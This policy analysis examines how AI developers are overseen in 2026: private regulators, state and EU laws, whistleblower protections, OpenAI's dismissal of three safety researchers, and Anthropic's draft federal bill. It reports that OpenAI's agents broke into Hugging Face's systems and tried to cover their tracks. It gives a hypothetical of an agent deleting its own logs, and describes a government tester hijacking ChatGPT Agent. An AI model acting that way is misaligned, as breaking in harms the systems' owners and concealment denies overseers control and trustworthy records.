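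Under this plan, developers can shop for a lenient regulator, as firms could shop for a lenient auditor under Gujarat's old scheme and bond issuers still can for a credit rating. The government's power to withdraw regulators' licenses is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if the government can tell a lenient regulator from an efficient one. That is feasible for common accidents but very hard for rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator's clients together have a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 2% chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has about a 90% chance of a clean record and the lenient one about 82%. The government would learn almost nothing from a decade of results, while developers might learn within months which regulator was easier to please.

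The government could recheck a random sample of each private regulator's work instead of waiting for accidents, but it would then need much of the expertise that private regulators were meant to provide.

### Certificates that limit liability

A related idea is to reward developers for voluntarily seeking certification. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed letting state-approved private organizations certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate as a defense in some injury lawsuits. Supporters hope this would persuade companies to accept stricter standards than a legislature could pass, and make it clearer to them what the law requires.

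The developer would again choose its own certifier, and it would have more reason to choose a lenient one. If a certificate saved a developer $300 million in expected damages, the developer could pay a friendly certifier far more than a careful review costs. A mistaken certificate could also weaken victims' case just when they had evidence that the certifier was wrong. David Sacks argues that the risk of lawsuits already gives developers good reason to be careful, but his argument would be much weaker if certificates reduced that risk.

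Insurers might apply the same private expertise with better incentives. A commentary in Fortune argues that independent evaluation would allow a market for AI risk insurance to emerge, because insurers currently have no trusted basis for judging catastrophic risks. An insurer that was lenient with a dangerous developer would have to pay the claims, whereas a certifier would mostly risk its reputation and license. This advantage disappears for a disaster large enough to bankrupt the insurer, because the insurer has little reason to worry about losses beyond what it could pay.

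### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute already test models under voluntary agreements. They don't depend on fees from developers, and they can be good at the work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American center found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The center's staff first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, but then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent to create an attack that worked in about half of their attempts.

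A developer can't replace a government tester with another testing firm, but under a voluntary agreement it can limit what it shares or stop cooperating. It could also share more with whichever government asked fewer questions. Compulsory testing would remove the developer's choice about whether to cooperate with its home government. It would also give developers, and a president who wanted to punish one of them, more reason to put political pressure on the tester.

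Testers from two governments are harder to influence than testers from one, and the British institute doesn't answer to the White House. But their expertise is less independent. METR is a partner of the British institute, belongs to the American center's consortium and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. If METR's methods miss a danger, some of these government bodies could miss it too.

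## What do AI laws require of developers and offer to insiders and regulators?

A law can make developers cooperate, but the laws on the most capable AI models are new and mostly require developers to describe their own precautions. Of the four main laws, only California's and the European Union's are in force as of December 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027.

### What the four laws require

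The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same thresholds and much of the same wording.

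All three state laws are about catastrophic risk. They define this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only a few listed ways a model could do this, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The EU's AI Act (2024) puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) lists these duties as evaluating the model, attacking it to find its weaknesses, and reporting serious incidents. A code of practice explains how developers can comply.

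| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, but safety plans and audits from 2028 | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Duty to publish | Safety plan, and a report on each new model | Same | Same | Summary of training data; the regulator can demand safety documents |
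| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly | None every year; developers must evaluate their own models |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff | No section of its own | Safety staff | EU Whistleblower Directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
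| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | Attorney general, with the emergency management agency | European Commission, through its AI Office |

In all three states, a developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Europe, developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, mainly the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring.

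The American laws became weaker before they took effect. Amendments to SB 53 reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower section, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. She objected that the original imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Lawmakers still won the shorter reporting deadline and the new office, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Lobbying may explain these changes, but Hochul could also have sincerely thought the first version was too vague.

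### Who can act on a published safety plan?

Anyone can read the plans that SB 53 requires, but developers decide what goes into them. The law doesn't set a level of danger at which a developer must hold back a model, so each developer sets its own thresholds, much as large banks estimated their own risks under Basel II.

The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own plan. This gives the plan some force, but it also encourages developers to write vague plans, because a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a promise never to release a model able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Developers can also change their plans, and they have 30 days to publish a major change and the reason for it.

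A journalist or a rival who notices a broken promise can complain, but only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. New York and Illinois also rule out private lawsuits over violations. The chance of punishment (*q*) therefore depends heavily on one official in each state.

The penalty is also small. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. If delaying a new model costs a developer $20 million a day, one day's delay costs 20 times that fine. A European fine could be much larger, since 3% of revenue is $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue.

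Published documents also probably don't reveal the most important problems. METR's criticism of Anthropic's public risk report, for example, relied on information that isn't public. That is one review of one company, and Anthropic is more open to evaluators than most companies. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details, though they must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

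More sensitive information goes to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and all frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents". Both kinds of report are exempt from public records requests. Starting in January 2027, the office will publish anonymized totals. Confidentiality may make developers more candid, but it means almost no one outside the state government can read the reports.

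The definition of an incident is narrow too. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control over a model only if it results in death or injury. No injuries were reported when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The break-in would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. There were signs of deception that summer, when OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But a company lawyer could easily argue that the risk was not catastrophic. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines don't help.

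### Illinois's auditors

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have access to experts in AI model safety.

These rules prevent the crudest deals, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next year. This arrangement was the main weakness of Gujarat's old scheme. The law doesn't require anyone to recheck the auditor's work, and rechecking it would be difficult because the developer can redact the report before state officials see it. The auditor is entitled to unredacted material, but the developer can restrict note-taking and copying.

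The audit also covers only whether the developer obeyed the law's rules on safety plans and disclosure, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak plan could pass. Still, the auditor must explain any significant departure from the plan. The developer must also keep the full report for five years after it withdraws the model, so a court could eventually see the report.

### Which warnings does the law protect?

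Unlike most whistleblower laws, SB 53 protects some warnings about legal conduct. It covers employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

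The law also makes retaliation harder to defend in court. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Luskin (2025) argues that the law falls short on whistleblowers but credits it with recognizing that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights.

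The section's biggest gap is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It wouldn't cover an engineer on the billing team who notices that an AI agent has been deleting its own activity logs. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer for reporting that the company had violated SB 53, but the deleted logs may not violate SB 53. Even a safety researcher might struggle to explain how deleted logs could lead to more than 50 deaths.

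Illinois's AI law protects the same staff as California's when they report the same dangers, but it leaves out California's rule on the burden of proof. It also extends the state's general Whistleblower Act to cover violations of the AI law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). New York's AI law has no whistleblower section, though the state's labor law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

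There is no equivalent federal law. Senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it has not become law. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if no law was broken. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, has a whistleblower section that covers contractors as well as employees, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

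In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports of AI Act violations. The Whistleblower Directive has protected people who make such reports from retaliation only since August 2026. The directive covers only reports of breaches of law, but the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. A broad duty on developers therefore gives whistleblowers broader protection. It is less clear how much these rules would help an employee in San Francisco, where American employment law applies.

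### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

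Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI says that all three researchers it dismissed violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in an open letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published the evidence, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the reasons the three say they were given are weak, but also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the dismissals grew out of a leak investigation.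 The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it signed an agreement with METR in November.

SB 53 is the most obvious law for the three to use, because OpenAI is based in San Francisco and they all worked on safety. But its list of people to whom employees can safely report does not include outside evaluators, so a conversation with an evaluator such as METR is not protected under the law, however serious the danger. This is a bad gap because an evaluator may be the outsider best able to understand a technical warning.

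Korbak's warnings inside the company have a better chance of counting as protected reports. He would have to show that he had reason to believe there was a specific and substantial danger, and a court might find a declining ability to monitor agents too general. If he succeeded and also showed that the warnings had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its own explanation rather than just cite a breach of trust. California's general whistleblower law could also apply if any of the three had reported a violation of law.

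Even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from speaking up if nobody explains it. Wang wrote that the message to her former colleagues was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". Under SB 53, a judge deciding whether to grant temporary relief, such as reinstatement, must consider the effect on other employees' willingness to speak up.

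### Who can halt a model?

None of the three state laws gives officials a specific power to halt a dangerous model. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. The US federal government's main tester of AI models has no such power.

That tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Hatheway 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Hatheway argues that CAISI is not independent of industry influence, and notes that it calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Its tests concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks. Mehta notes that it has no mandate to collect incident reports or enforce anything. A few weeks after the May agreements, President Trump signed an order to set up federal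 reviews of new models, but Roll Call (2026) reports that these are also voluntary.

The government has nevertheless used export controls to halt models. Anthropic had to suspend access to two of its models on June 12, 2026, and the government lifted the controls on June 30, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Congress did not design export controls for this purpose, and they leave officials a lot of discretion.

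### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that would replace much of this discretion with a strict test. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, imminent disaster that would kill or badly injure over 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge in Washington of the danger, and no other federal agency could halt a model on its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

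Wiblin adds that the commerce secretary would have to approve each case personally and show that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would not defer to the department's expertise, and each order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again. Keeping a model off the market for a year would take nine orders in a row. If the government had an independent 90% chance of winning each one, it would win all nine only 39% of the time. The real odds would probably be better, since a judge convinced once might be easier to convince again, but a developer would get many chances to win.

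The test would depend on judgment, although its numbers make it look like a fixed rule. Nobody can measure whether an unreleased model will imminently cause $1 billion in damage. Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent.

The draft's strictest limits are also poorly placed to prevent capture by industry, because they make it hard for officials to act, while the secretary could help a developer just by never going to court. The draft would usefully require an outside evaluator who found an imminent danger to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but the department would not then have to do anything. The Great American AI Act would require evaluators to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to prosecutors and would let state attorneys general sue developers in some circumstances.

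Anthropic's draft would override state rules on outside audits, incident reports and publishing risks, and replace them with federal duties. These include regular outside evaluations, which neither California nor New York requires. Developers could pay their evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the results. In June, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had said that state rules should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposals.

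*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt dangerous models, and that it may make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. But the legal scholar Charlie Bullock, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information. He agreed that its shutdown power was weaker than the FRONTIER Act's, but thought this might make sense for someone who did not trust the president to use such a power responsibly.

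Anthropic has good reason for that distrust, given what happened to its models in June, but it also has a commercial interest in making its models hard to stop, and the draft serves both. An Anthropic spokesperson called the policies sensible. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the company promised to revise the draft after the criticism. According to Wiblin, the changes Anthropic has described would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not halt a model. He suggests also letting state attorneys general ask the Washington court for an order. The government would still have to persuade a judge, but a single cabinet secretary could no longer prevent a case by failing to act.

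### What could one actor switch off?

Congress could disable the most safeguards at once, because a single federal law could override the publication, incident and audit rules of all three states. The Great American AI Act would restrict state laws on AI development for three years, after which its own main duties would also expire. Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), considered it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law.

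The November 2026 elections made a broad federal override of state AI laws less likely. Democrats, who have mostly resisted attempts to weaken state safeguards, won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The old Congress can still pass a bill before then, and Mowshowitz feared that Anthropic's draft was meant for that purpose. From January, Democrats will need President Trump's signature for a stronger law, so a compromise might still trade some state powers for federal ones. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money from states over their AI rules, but his campaign against those rules had stalled in the courts by June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

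The president already controls the federal safeguards. CAISI and the office that runs export controls both belong to the Commerce Department. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would also register evaluators and decide whether to go to court. One commerce secretary could therefore end CAISI's testing, ignore the evaluators' warnings and decline to stop a model. The federal government can also weaken California's SB 53 through its contracts with developers, because the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with them.

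A state attorney general who doesn't want to sue can leave the requirements for published plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits almost entirely unenforced. The developer can also weaken them by writing a vaguer plan, redacting more and choosing another auditor.

Two safeguards are mostly outside this control. One is the European Commission, which doesn't answer to Washington and can impose fines large enough to matter. But a developer could keep a dangerous model for its own use, and Mehta points out that internal AI tools remain largely outside any formal regime, including Europe's. The other is that employees in California can sue over retaliation without the attorney general's help. Such a lawsuit might reveal facts that neither the company nor the government wanted to publish, but an employee must first be willing to risk their career.
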